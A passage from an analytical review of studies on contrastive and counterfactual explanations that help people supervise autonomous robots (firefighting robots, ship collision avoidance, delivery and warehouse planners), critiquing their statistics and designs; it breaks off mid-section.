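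The capacity trust result (W = 142) is also consistent with a paired test in which 19 pairs differed. Pairing unrelated participants makes the result depend on their order in the data file. The test was also one-sided, meaning that it checked only for a rise in trust. The poster *Contrastive explanations for firefighting robots* confirms that Wu had predicted a rise. A two-sided version of the same paired test gives a p-value of about 0.059.

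Wu predicted that satisfaction would rise too, and used a one-sided test for a rise. Satisfaction fell instead, which is why the results report a p-value of 0.97 with a t of 1.97. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.056. The evidence that satisfaction fell is therefore about as strong as the evidence that trust rose, although Wu calls only the rise in trust significant.

By the Welch calculation, the evidence for the three differences is about equally strong, but it is only suggestive because all three narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. With four outcomes tested, one or two differences like these can easily turn up by chance. The calculation is also rough for the override rates because most supervisors never overrode anything.

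The experiment was also too small. With 20 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Wu's three differences are each about 0.6. If the true effect were that size, an experiment this small would miss it more than half the time, and a reliable test would need about 45 people per group.

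### What fewer overrides could mean

Even if the drop in overrides is real, its cause is unclear. Wu suggests that the counterfactual values helped people understand the robot and therefore agree with it, but also that people were less satisfied because they now understood the robot's decisions and disliked them. These explanations conflict unless they apply to different people, and the study can't support either because it did not measure understanding. Some participants complained about slow messages, and two of them about inconsistent capital letters, so satisfaction may partly reflect problems unrelated to the explanations.

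The override rates are based on very few overrides. *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024) reports on what looks like the same baseline group, whose members made 16 overrides in total, an average of 0.8 each, with nobody making more than three. Given the published average and spread, only seven or eight people can have made all 16, and three or four of them must have overridden the robot three times each. A game had roughly 13 allocations, so Wu's counterfactual group must have made only about four overrides in total. Adding or removing a couple of students who often overrode the robot, in either group, would have changed the result.

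The override rate also counts both the decisions supervisors take from the robot and those they hand back to it. Taking fewer would mean leaving the robot more power, while handing fewer back would mean keeping more responsibility themselves.

Wu did not score which allocations deserved an override, so the lower rate could reflect better judgement, a stricter criterion or less attention. This game probably could not have distinguished between these explanations, because the robot almost never misallocated a decision by the raters' standard. Ibanez gives a threshold of 4.1 for the students' robot, and the raters' survey had suggested 4.2. An ideal supervisor would therefore have overridden almost nothing. Fewer overrides would mean fewer false alarms, but a supervisor who had stopped reading the messages would do just as well. Testing whether supervisors catch wrong decisions would require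 a robot that makes more of them.

### Four other theses, one baseline group

Wu's thesis was one of at least five from the same course in 2024. The other four covered the same questions about trust, satisfaction and overrides, but each changed the robot's explanation in a different way. Each had 20 people per group.

Pandeva gave supervisors general rules about when the robot hands over decisions. Some were not very helpful. In one message, the robot asked the supervisor to decide on a rescue and added that, with a distant victim and a high temperature, the score exceeds the threshold in 30.77 percent of cases. This means the robot usually makes such decisions itself, so the rule does little to explain why it handed this one over. Pandeva found no significant differences.

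Ibanez shortened the messages and simplified the charts each time a type of decision came up again, reasoning that people need less explanation as they gain experience. This made no significant difference either. In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrilă (2024) hid the chart until the supervisor asked for it and found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction. According to Negrilă's poster, how often people pressed the button for extra information was only weakly related to how much they trusted the robot.

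Pietroianu replaced the chart with text that gave the same information. People who read the text reported more trust and satisfaction and overrode the robot slightly more often, but Pietroianu did not test these differences for significance. The text group was also better educated and more inclined to trust technology to begin with.

At least four of the five theses almost certainly used the same 20 people as their baseline. Wu, Ibanez and Pietroianu report the same baseline means for capacity trust, satisfaction and overrides, apart from rounding. Pietroianu's standard deviations are slightly smaller than Wu's, as expected if Pietroianu divided by 20 and Wu by 19. Pandeva does not report means, but the baseline group had the same numbers of men and women as Pietroianu's and the same mix of gaming experience, and only one person's level of education differs. Pietroianu also says that the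 baseline data came first because other studies would use them. Negrilă also had 20 baseline participants, but no published figures show whether they were the same people.

The one baseline score that differs is average moral trust, which Ibanez reports as 5.32 instead of 5.05. Dropping one person's score of zero gives the higher figure. The questionnaire let people answer that an item did not fit the robot, so this person may have thought that a robot cannot be moral at all, rather than that this one was very immoral. Without that zero, the difference in moral trust between Wu's two groups shrinks from 0.34 to about 0.07.

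Sharing a baseline saves work but causes two problems. First, Wu describes random assignment, but if the baseline games were over before the counterfactual version started, participants were not randomly assigned between those two groups. Anything else that changed in the meantime, such as how the students explained the game, could also have affected the results. Second, the comparisons are not independent. If the 20 baseline participants were unusually sceptical, every new explanation would appear to raise trust.

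There are signs of this:

| Explanation | Capacity trust | Moral trust | Satisfaction | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart (shared baseline) | 5.38 | 5.05 | 3.89 | 0.06 |
| Chart and counterfactual values (Wu) | 5.82 | 5.39 | 3.59 | 0.016 |
| Increasingly abstract (Ibanez) | 5.53 | 5.73 | 3.82 | 0.029 |
| Text instead of chart (Pietroianu) | 5.89 | 5.73 | 4.08 | 0.08 |

All three groups with a new explanation reported more capacity trust than the baseline group, and Pandeva's rank statistics suggest the same pattern. The text group, which saw no counterfactual values, trusted the robot slightly more than Wu's group did. Ibanez's group also overrode the robot less often than the baseline group, and the ranks suggest that Pandeva's did too. A direct comparison of overrides in Wu's and Ibanez's groups, again calculated from the published summaries, gives a p-value of about 0.4. The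 rise in trust and the drop in overrides may therefore have more to do with the baseline group than with counterfactuals.

The drop in satisfaction is harder to dismiss this way. Wu's group was the least satisfied in the table by a fair margin, while Pandeva's was, if anything, more satisfied than the baseline. People may find extra numbers annoying when they aren't shown the decision those numbers would have led to.

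Pandeva and Ibanez both suspect that the robot's behaviour mattered more than its explanations. The robot followed its guidelines and rescued people, so students in every group trusted it. The baseline explanation was already fairly detailed, which left little room for improvement. Ibanez suggests comparing against a message without the chart, and a larger experiment made that comparison the following year.

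### Explaining what could go wrong

In the 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, 72 people supervised both robots. The less autonomous robot, with a threshold of 3.5, left 71 percent of decisions to the human, and the more autonomous robot, with a threshold of 5.0, left 19 percent. By the 4.2 standard, the more autonomous robot regularly kept decisions it should have handed over, so its supervisors had mistakes to catch.

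Each person got one of three explanations. All three described the situation and the options and gave the moral sensitivity score. The first contained only this, the second added a feature attribution chart, and the third added an explanation of consequences. The researchers could write the consequence explanations by hand beforehand because they knew how the game worked, including that iron sometimes falls from the roof and blocks the exit when the robot extinguishes the fire first. A real robot would have to predict such consequences and might get them wrong.

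People overrode the robot more when they saw consequences than when they saw either of the other explanations. Showing the feature attribution had no detectable effect on overrides compared with showing no additional information. This affects how to interpret Wu's result, because Wu added counterfactual values to a feature attribution chart, which had little effect on overrides in the larger study.

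The kind of override also changed. People who saw consequences took decisions away from the robot more often, which was usually the override needed. A follow-up test of this pattern gave a very small p-value, but judging by the published statistics, it treated about 1,900 allocations from only 72 people as independent. Some people override more than others, so the true uncertainty is larger. The effect was also small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison of override rates per person avoids the independence problem and was also significant (p < 0.05).

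With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took over more of its decisions once the sensitivity score passed 4.1. In the other two groups, the share of decisions taken over stayed flat, which suggests that people took over sensitive and less sensitive decisions about equally often. This difference suggests that the consequence explanations improved discrimination, at least by the 4.2 standard. However, Verhagen and colleagues did not calculate d-prime, and each plotted point is based on about 25 allocations on average, sometimes only 12.

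It is also unclear what people were responding to. Everyone could see the sensitivity score, and a supervisor could discriminate perfectly using that alone, by taking over whenever it reached 4.2, but apparently few did. Perhaps a score of 4.5 means little to people until they also read that a firefighter might get hurt. One participant who saw the consequences explained an override by saying that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", which sounds like a reaction to both the score and the consequences.

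Even so, people did not correct most of the robot's mistakes. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a score of 4.2 or higher, its supervisors took over only 27 percent of the time on average. This rate varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Only 53 percent of participants noticed any difference between the two robots, although one asked them to decide almost four times as often as the other. Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

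The explanations did not measurably change either kind of trust. People who saw consequences overrode the robot more but did not report trusting it less, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the main finding. Moral trust did depend on autonomy, averaging 5.81 for the robot that involved people more and 5.44 for the one that involved them less.

Interviews with 22 of the participants suggest some reasons why people took over from the robot. Those without additional information mentioned safety, performance and whether the robot could do the job. Five people who saw consequences and four who saw the chart also mentioned human control and responsibility. These answers can't fully explain the difference in overrides, because people who saw the chart gave similar reasons but didn't override the robot more often. The number of people interviewed was also very small.

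### Measuring meaningful human control

Verhagen and colleagues also wanted to know how much meaningful human control people had. This is the idea that humans should remain in control of autonomous systems, and therefore morally responsible for what those systems do. It originally had two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons, and tracing requires that someone involved in designing or using it properly understands its behaviour and its effects. A supervisor who presses the buttons without knowing what the robot is doing would not have meaningful control.

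The experiment turned this into five scores, each between 0 and 1:

- operational control, from seven questions about matters such as time pressure and comfort with the decisions
- involvement, the share of correct answers to questions about the situation in the building
- understanding, the share of correct answers to questions about the robot's behaviour
- interaction, the share of allocations that the supervisor handled correctly
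- responsibility, from two questions about how morally responsible the person and the robot were

The game paused twice for the questions about the building and the robot. A person's overall score was the lowest of their five scores, so someone who scored 0.8 for operational control, 0.7 for involvement, 0.4 for understanding, 0.9 for interaction and 0.8 for responsibility would get 0.4 overall. The reasoning is that control is limited by its weakest part, since quick reactions don't make up for having no idea what the robot is doing.

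People scored 51 percent on average with the less autonomous robot and 47 percent with the more autonomous one, a small but significant difference. Verhagen and colleagues recommend involving people more, partly for this reason.

Some of the difference comes from the scoring, though. With the less autonomous robot, any override counted as a mistake, so a supervisor who never used the override button got a perfect interaction score. The same passive supervisor would have missed every decision between 4.2 and 5.0 with the more autonomous robot. Interaction was the lowest of the five scores in 19 percent of cases with the more autonomous robot, but in only 1 percent with the other. The less autonomous robot was easier to supervise in this respect, which is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that people supervised it more skilfully. The 27 percent figure and people's stated preferences are better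 evidence for more involvement.

The explanations had no significant effect on overall control. Such an effect is hard to find because the overall score is the lowest of the scores for the separate parts. Understanding was the most common weak point, at 39 percent of cases, and when it sets the overall score, improving another part doesn't change the result. The weakest part did seem to differ between groups. Interaction was weakest in only 4 percent of cases with consequence explanations, compared with 10 percent with feature attributions and 16 percent with no additional information. Operational control was weakest in 24 percent of cases with consequence explanations, compared with about 16 or 17 percent in the other two groups. People who saw the consequences may have stepped in more appropriately and felt more pressed for time as a result.

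The interaction score also depends on the 4.2 standard. A supervisor who reasonably thinks that robots may handle anything up to 4.8 would be scored as making misses for acting on that opinion. Verhagen and colleagues expect that moving the threshold would change little, because they used it only to score interaction. But moving it would change the 27 percent figure.

### An idea left for later

Verhagen and colleagues did not include counterfactual explanations. They suggest explanations of what would have led to a different allocation as future work, a year after Wu's thesis, which two of them had supervised. The more autonomous robot would be a good place to try them, because it makes mistakes of a known kind. A counterfactual might help by showing that a decision was close. For example, at a score of 4.9, just below the robot's threshold of 5.0, a very small change would have made the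 robot hand the decision over. But a supervisor would still have to suspect that the threshold was too high.

The idea was still untested in April 2026, when the doctoral dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) brought together the 2025 experiment and several others. Its new firefighting study instead compares steering a real robot by joystick with using a system that proposes three destinations, explains them and drives to whichever one the person picks.

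Only four people tried both systems in person. They crashed less often with the proposing robot (a median of 0.5 crashes instead of 3), but they explored fewer rooms and found fewer victims. The screen included a chart comparing the features of the best and worst destinations, which comes close to showing a rejected alternative, but two of the four hardly used it. Another 26 people, who only watched videos, judged the proposing system more work and less usable than the joystick. A firefighting expert who watched the same videos preferred the proposing system because steering by camera is difficult in smoke.

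### Counterfactuals that help people predict the robot

In an earlier Delft thesis, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, Zhang (2022) tested counterfactual explanations but measured whether people felt in control, not how they used an override. In the thesis's simulated rescue, the person in charge sets the priorities at the start and the robot then acts on them. The person ranks characteristics of victims, such as age, gender and vital signs, and specifies for each one which victims should come first. The robot compares victims on the highest-ranked characteristic and moves to the next one if that does not decide who comes first.

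Half of the 34 participants received explanations, each with two parts. The first part showed whom the robot would rescue next and which characteristic had decided the choice. Zhang calls this part "consequential", but it showed the result of the participant's own priorities, whereas the consequence explanations in the 2025 study described what might happen under each option. The second part was counterfactual and showed whom the robot would have rescued if the participant had set other priorities. Participants could use this information next time because it was based on a change to their instructions rather than to the facts of the fire.

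Zhang chose this combination after consulting one part-time firefighter, who ranked five kinds of explanation on seven questions. The combination came first on four questions, including which explanation gave the most control, but last on which was easiest to understand.

Zhang measured situation awareness, meaning how well people know what is happening and what will happen next, by stopping the game after each round and asking questions. People who received explanations got 41 percent of the answers right overall, compared with 30 percent for the others. On questions about what would happen next, the scores were 40 and 26 percent. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.029 and p = 0.036). Six questions were about what would happen next, so the second difference is less than one extra correct answer per person.

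This is encouraging, because a supervisor who can predict what the robot will do has more time to object. But it is weak evidence for counterfactuals in particular, since the two parts of the explanation always appeared together. One of the questions was whom the robot would rescue next, and the first part already states the answer, so the gain might have been just as large without the counterfactual.

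Zhang also asked the 17 people who had received explanations to compare the two parts. They were almost evenly divided on which was easier to understand and which was better for predicting what the robot would do. Fourteen said the counterfactual was more helpful for understanding causes, and 11 said it better showed that the robot had understood their priorities. If people had no preference, a result of 14 out of 17 would be unlikely, but it is weaker evidence because it was one of four questions. The 11 out of 17 could easily be chance. People's overall scores for the two parts did not differ significantly.

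The explanations did not make people feel more in control. People who received them rated their control at 3.10 out of 5, and those who did not rated it at 3.12. The difference was larger between people who often played computer games (3.44) and those who rarely did (2.96).

One reason may be that participants could not act on what they learned. After setting the priorities, they could only watch. One complained, "I could not override its choice of victim." Six mentioned feeling that they hardly took part in the task. Better predictions might still lead to better overrides when the system allows them, but Zhang's experiment could not show that.

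Zhang had also added victims and sped up the robot to make the game harder, because everyone in a pilot had scored full marks on the first set of questions. Some participants then ran out of time to read the explanations and skipped the second part, the counterfactual.

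## Comparing a robot's plan with a rival plan

Unlike Zhang's counterfactuals, a plan comparison leaves the robot's instructions unchanged. It is easiest to produce with planners that score every candidate plan by adding up penalties for factors such as danger and delay, then pick the plan with the lowest total. These planners have already calculated the penalties for each rejected plan, so a program can look up which ones were higher than the chosen plan's.

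In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built comparisons like this for a ship that plans its own manoeuvres to avoid collisions. When the planner predicts a risk of collision, it proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor either approves or overrides by taking control of the ship.

### How the program finds a foil and a reason

The planner simulates a set of possible trajectories, each of which shifts the autopilot's speed and course by a fixed amount. For each trajectory τ, it calculates seven costs and adds them up:

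φ(τ) = f₁(τ) + f₂(τ) + … + f₇(τ)

The planner gives each candidate trajectory seven penalties. One measures the risk of hitting another vessel, and two cover the international collision rules and transitions between manoeuvres. The other four apply to departing from the autopilot's speed and course, and to changing speed or course from one moment to the next. For five seconds, the ship follows the trajectory with the lowest total penalty, and then the planner starts again.

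The supervisor's screen shows two foils, or alternative plans. The first is the original route. For the second, Jose and colleagues picked a characteristic that a mariner might expect in that situation, such as a turn to port (left), a turn to starboard (right) or a lower speed. The program discards every trajectory without that characteristic and uses the best-scoring one that remains.

It then compares the two trajectories one cost at a time, calculating f(foil) − f(chosen) for each. The explanation states the cost with the largest difference, which is where the chosen trajectory has the biggest advantage over the foil. Because the raw numbers would mean little to a mariner, a template converts risk into the distance at which the two ships will pass, for example, and a broken rule into its number. The screen shows only one reason per foil to avoid overloading the supervisor.

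Supervisors also need time to read the explanation, so the program simulates the voyage ahead until the planner's speed or course first differs from the autopilot's. It then explains that manoeuvre before the ship gets there.

### Four mariners and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues showed this screen to four experienced mariners, who all held or had held senior deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters in calm conditions, two with a single vessel and two with several. They could pause and rewind the videos, and they wrote down whether they accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. Afterwards they answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave comments.

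All four mariners accepted the first two manoeuvres, and three accepted the fourth. But three declined the third, in which two vessels were approaching head-on. They wanted to talk to the other ships and then make a different manoeuvre that breaks a collision rule, which might be safe if the ships agreed to it. The planner penalises breaking the rules but doesn't account for what other captains might agree to, so comparing its costs could not have addressed the mariners' reason for declining.

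The fourth mariner accepted the same manoeuvre and said that the comparison had helped them decide. Nobody can tell who was right, because the simulated vessels kept going straight ahead and had no crew to contact.

The mariners found the explanations useful for supervising the ship and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and the extra reading added to their workload. One hardly looked at the explanations in the first encounter because the trajectory on the map was clear enough. Three of the four would have preferred to choose the alternative themselves. One remarked that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so an alternative with reduced speed is not much use.

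Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are an effective method for supporting supervision, but their study cannot show that because nobody supervised the ship without explanations. The mariners might have made the same 16 decisions anyway. The researchers do say that further work is needed on whether explanations help people decide what to accept, and they warn that people may have liked the explanations partly because they were new.

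### The chosen plan always wins

The planner picked the trajectory with the lowest total cost, so any foil from the same set has an equal or higher total. If the foil's total is higher, at least one of its seven costs must be higher, so the program can always give a reason in favour of the chosen plan, even if the cost function is badly wrong. For example, a planner that gave no weight to collisions could justify a dangerous course by correctly stating that the course stays closer to the autopilot's route.

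Suppose a planner has only three costs, for risk, rules and detour. It chooses a starboard turn that costs 2, 1 and 6, a total of 9. The foil is a port turn that costs 8, 1 and 2, a total of 11. The starboard turn gains six points on risk and loses four on detour, so the explanation reads: "Turning to starboard keeps a greater distance from the other ship." This is true, but there are several ways in which the port turn could still be the better choice:

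| What the supervisor knows or wants | Starboard turn (chosen) | Port turn (foil) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the planner has got wrong | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 | Starboard |
| Detours matter twice as much | 2 + 1 + 12 = 15 | 8 + 1 + 4 = 13 | Port |
| The risks are half as large | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | Port |
| Fishing nets to starboard add a cost of 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 | Port |

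In the last three rows the supervisor should override, but the explanation is the same in all four.

If detours matter twice as much as the planner assumes, perhaps because the ship is low on fuel, the supervisor needs to know that the starboard turn has the longer detour. An explanation that gives only the largest gain leaves this out. The port turn becomes the better choice once detours matter more than 1.5 times as much as the planner assumes, so the supervisor could prefer it without disagreeing very strongly with the planner.

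When the planner has overestimated the risk, the explanation at least mentions the relevant factor, distance. A supervisor who can see the other ship already turning away may doubt that distance is a problem. But "a greater distance" sounds like a good reason, and a supervisor who accepts it without question will approve the starboard turn.

The planner's objective has no term for the fishing nets, just as it has none for the mariners' wish to talk to the other ships. The gains and losses on the screen would therefore not include the nets, so the supervisor has to think of them while reading about something else.

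How the program selects the foil can also mislead people. Suppose there is also a sharper port turn, which scores 3, 1 and 8, a total of 12. The program shows the gentler port turn because its total is one point lower. The supervisor reads that turning to port would bring the ships much closer together and may decide that any port turn is dangerous, without ever seeing that the sharper one is nearly as safe as the starboard turn.

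### Showing the losses as well

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed explanations that include the losses. Their robot delivers packages in a building and has to weigh travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, which means driving through private areas. Like the ship's planner, it minimises a weighted sum. (The MDP in the title is a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when actions have uncertain results.)

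For each of the three objectives, the program looks for a plan that does better on that objective than the chosen one. It considers only Pareto-optimal plans, which cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The explanation then states what the robot would gain and lose with the alternative, and that the gain is not worth the loss. For example, another route might be five minutes shorter but have 0.4 more expected collisions. If no plan does better on a given objective, the explanation says so.

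People can then check the trade-off against their own priorities. If someone values a second of travel time at $1, the shorter route saves them $300. Because it also causes 0.4 extra collisions, they should prefer it only if a collision costs them less than $750, regardless of the value the robot assigns to the time saved.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people can do this. They recruited 106 people online and excluded seven whose answers showed they had not understood the task. Each remaining participant received a list of prices for time, collisions and intrusiveness, then said whether each of three delivery routes was the best available at those prices and how confident they were. Half of the routes in the study were the best available, and the robot had planned the other half with different priorities.

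Everyone saw the route on a map along with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with their gains and losses, while the 49 people in the control group did not. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. For an average participant and an average question, the published coefficients imply these rates of correct answers:

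| | Route fits the participant's priorities | Route does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

People with explanations had 3.8 times the odds of answering correctly, which Sukkerd and colleagues describe as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.3 for routes that fit and 1.7 for routes that did not.

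The effect is still large. If rejecting a route counts as an override, the hit rate rose from 44 to 75 percent and the false-alarm rate fell from 32 to 11 percent. D-prime therefore increased from about 0.3, barely better than guessing, to about 1.9. These estimates can't show whether the criterion also changed, because the statistical model assumes that explanations help equally with both kinds of route. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant evidence against that assumption.

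Explanations raised people's confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, which seems justified given how much accuracy improved. But people were just as confident about routes that did not fit their priorities as about routes that did, even though they were wrong more often about the routes that did not fit. A supervisor's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to when the robot needs checking.

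It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped. The control group had to work out from the map whether a better route existed, while the other group could calculate the cost of the alternatives on the screen. If one was cheaper than the robot's route, the robot had not chosen the best route. A plain list of alternatives with their figures might have worked just as well, without any statement about which trade-offs are worth making, but no group received one.

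The task was also easier than real supervision. Participants had exact prices for everything, could use a calculator and had no deadline, and the robot's estimates were always correct. The experiment shows that people can recognise a plan with the wrong priorities if they know their own priorities precisely. It didn't test whether they would notice a false estimate or a missing cost.

### Reasons that leave out the alternative

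Some explanations that researchers call contrastive never mention the alternative to the robot's decision. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) explains a robot's route across a grid map with sentences such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route."

The program does compare alternatives to produce this sentence. From square 10 the robot can go east, with an expected distance of 5.667 squares, or south, with 9.667. The difference is greater than zero, so the program treats square 10 as a critical point where the choice matters. It also counts the choices that remain at later critical points. There are four after going east and two after going south, so a second possible reason is that going east leaves the most flexible route. But someone reading the explanation doesn't learn that the alternative was going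 south, or how much longer it would have been.

Chen and colleagues asked 100 people online to rate six kinds of explanation, and a version with no explanation, on three maps. People said they understood a move better when the text gave a reason for it, either distance or flexibility, than when it only stated the move. The distance reason also made them trust the explanation more, but the flexibility reason hardly did.

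People who saw only the critical points described took less time but rated their own understanding lower than people who saw every move described. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the full version, which described the critical points and gave reasons for them, would improve understanding. It did not, though it was quicker to process than the description of every move. They still conclude that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall, but their results support this only for reasons given separately, not for reasons combined with critical points.

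People's preferences were similar. They preferred the reason about distance to the bare statement of the move (46 percent to 38), and they also preferred the reason about flexibility to the bare statement (48 percent to 32). But more people preferred the description of every move (57.7 percent) than the description of critical points (26.3 percent). When people chose between the full version and versions with a single feature, 28.7 percent chose the full version and between 20.7 and 27 percent chose each of the others.

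All the routes in this experiment were optimal, so nobody had to find a bad one. The ratings show which explanations people felt they understood. Participants in the delivery experiment felt equally sure about good and bad routes, so such feelings may be a poor guide to whether people could catch a mistake.

### Letting the supervisor ask for another plan

The mariners who wanted to choose the alternative themselves were asking for something that planning researchers had already built. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a general method for planners that produce a schedule of actions:

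1. The user asks why the plan contains A rather than B.
2. The program turns B into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
5. The screen shows both plans side by side and highlights the differences.

The user can then ask another question about either plan. In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets, and the plan takes 20.003 minutes. The user asks why Tom doesn't load the second one. The program adds a condition to the goal that becomes true only when Tom has loaded that pallet, so the planner has to find a plan in which he does. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer.

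The planner may satisfy a constraint in a useless way. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has him set it up, but nobody uses it. The new plan takes 23.004 minutes, so the user's suggestion seems to waste three minutes. The user probably had a purpose that the constraint did not express. Krarup and colleagues offer a stricter version of the constraint that requires the action to contribute to the goal.

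To find out which constraints people would need, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of seven types that the program can handle. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan rather than left out.

This method can also produce a rival that beats the chosen plan. The chosen plan is certain to win only if the planner has found the lowest-cost plan. Many planning problems are too hard for that, so the planner returns the best plan it has found when time runs out. Adding a constraint can steer the search away from a dead end and towards a better plan. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 constrained versions of 12 problems. The planner found no solution in time for 86 of them, but for the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals.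 One constraint reduced the cost of a plan from about 256 to 171.

A supervisor who asks "why not B?" may discover that B is better even by the planner's own costs. This can reveal that the planner searched poorly, but it won't reveal errors in the costs themselves, because the program uses the same costs to compare the plans.

Users can, however, adopt the constrained plan even if it scores worse by the planner's measure. Krarup and colleagues expect this when users have preferences that are missing from the planner's model. The planner must be able to represent the constraint, though. A ship's officer could ask for a port turn, but not for a conversation with the other captain if the planner has no such action.

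In a final experiment, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw them side by side without highlighting. The group with highlighting was more satisfied, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3. The published p-value of about 0.0000001 is too small for the t-value of 5.57 if the test compared only 20 people. It would fit if the test counted each person's answers to about eight questions as separate observations, which exaggerates the certainty. Both groups could see the alternative plan, so the experiment tested the effect of highlighting rather than the effect of showing an alternative. It did not test whether anyone could spot a bad plan, and the warehouse plan was already optimal.

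### Why the other plan is worse

Several of these volunteers could see that the other plan took longer, but they also wanted to know the logic behind the choice. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, describe a program that looks for it by removing conditions from the planning problem until the original plan and the constrained plan are equally good. For example, if a delivery takes longer with truck 2 because it has to go the long way round, removing the weight limit on a bridge might make the two trucks equally fast, which would show that the weight limit is a cause of the difference.

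This would help a supervisor because they can check a weight limit. If the limit predates work to strengthen the bridge, the planner is using outdated information and truck 2 may be fine.

People don't always find such causes on their own. Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems and asked each person for eight explanations, either of a difference between plans or of why a constraint made a problem unsolvable. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. The researchers extracted 265 separate reasons from these explanations and tested each by removing it from the problem. Removing the reason closed the gap between the plans completely in 159 cases, partly in 58, and not at all in 48.

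In one problem, a satellite took longer to photograph its targets when it had to use a particular instrument. Many people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate an extra instrument, but the satellite could do that while doing other tasks. A supervisor who sees only two plans side by side could easily make the same kind of mistake, and then accept or override the robot's plan for the wrong reason.

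Other researchers have made re-planning more widely usable. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends it to hybrid problems, which combine separate steps with quantities that change continuously. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate ordinary questions for a planner and its answers back into ordinary language. For example, if a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the planner works out which goals conflict, and the system answers that the children would have to miss their sports match. In a pilot study, people often had trouble thinking of questions and asked only a few kinds, so the system also suggests questions. Supervisors could be limited in the same way, because re-planning on request helps only those who know what to ask.

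A robot can also offer a comparison without waiting for a question. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that has been told to bring a drink and has a valid plan for each available drink. The robot compares the plans by cost, duration and number of tasks, decides which is better and describes the differences. The researchers point out that the person may prefer the plan that the robot ranked lower, so the description can also serve as a request for help. In their evaluation, the descriptions were shorter and less repetitive than those of an earlier program, but they did not measure the descriptions' effect on people.

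*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals more directly with the problem of wrong costs. Its robot learns from people what to value, and when it is unsure how much a feature of the task matters, it names the feature and asks for a demonstration. In the earlier example, it might ask how much a detour matters instead of arguing that its route is safer. But this only works when the robot detects its uncertainty about a feature, so it would not have asked about the fishing nets.

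## Questioning how tasks are divided among a team

When several robots share the work, a supervisor can also question how the tasks are divided. Suppose robot A needs 4 minutes for task 1 and 6 for task 2, while robot B needs 5 and 9. The system gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, and the team finishes in 6 minutes. The supervisor asks why A didn't get task 1, since it is faster at that task than B. If the system re-plans with A on task 1, B has to do task 2, and the team needs 9 minutes.

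A is faster at both tasks, but it saves three minutes on task 2 and only one on task 1, which is easy to miss when thinking about task 1 alone. The comparison also exposes an estimate, because the foil's 9 minutes are simply the time that B supposedly needs for task 2:

| Task allocation | A works for | B works for | Team finishes in | Team finishes in, if B needs only 5 minutes for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
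| A does task 2, B does task 1 (chosen) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| A does task 1, B does task 2 (foil) | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

If a mechanic gave B a better gripper yesterday and B now needs only 5 minutes for task 2, the supervisor's allocation is the faster one, as it would be for any time under 6 minutes. A supervisor who reads only "Your allocation takes three minutes longer" can't tell that the comparison uses B's old time. If the message adds "because B needs nine minutes for task 2", a supervisor who knows about the new gripper can object.

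People often can't tell from watching a robot why it divides tasks as it does. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a robot divided a shared task between itself and a person. When it used its own criteria, only 31 percent of participants correctly identified them, and 38 percent said they could not understand the allocation. One participant preferred this version to giving the robot voice commands, trusting that the robot was optimising the collaboration.

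### How CE-MRS answers a question

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that shows such estimates on screen and explains plans for teams of robots with different speeds and equipment. A person first enters a problem specification covering what each robot can do, how fast it moves, what each task requires and which tasks have to come first. From this, a planner produces the task allocation, a schedule and a motion plan (the robots' routes). A mistake in the specification can produce a bad plan even when the planner works perfectly.

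The program then answers questions in five steps:

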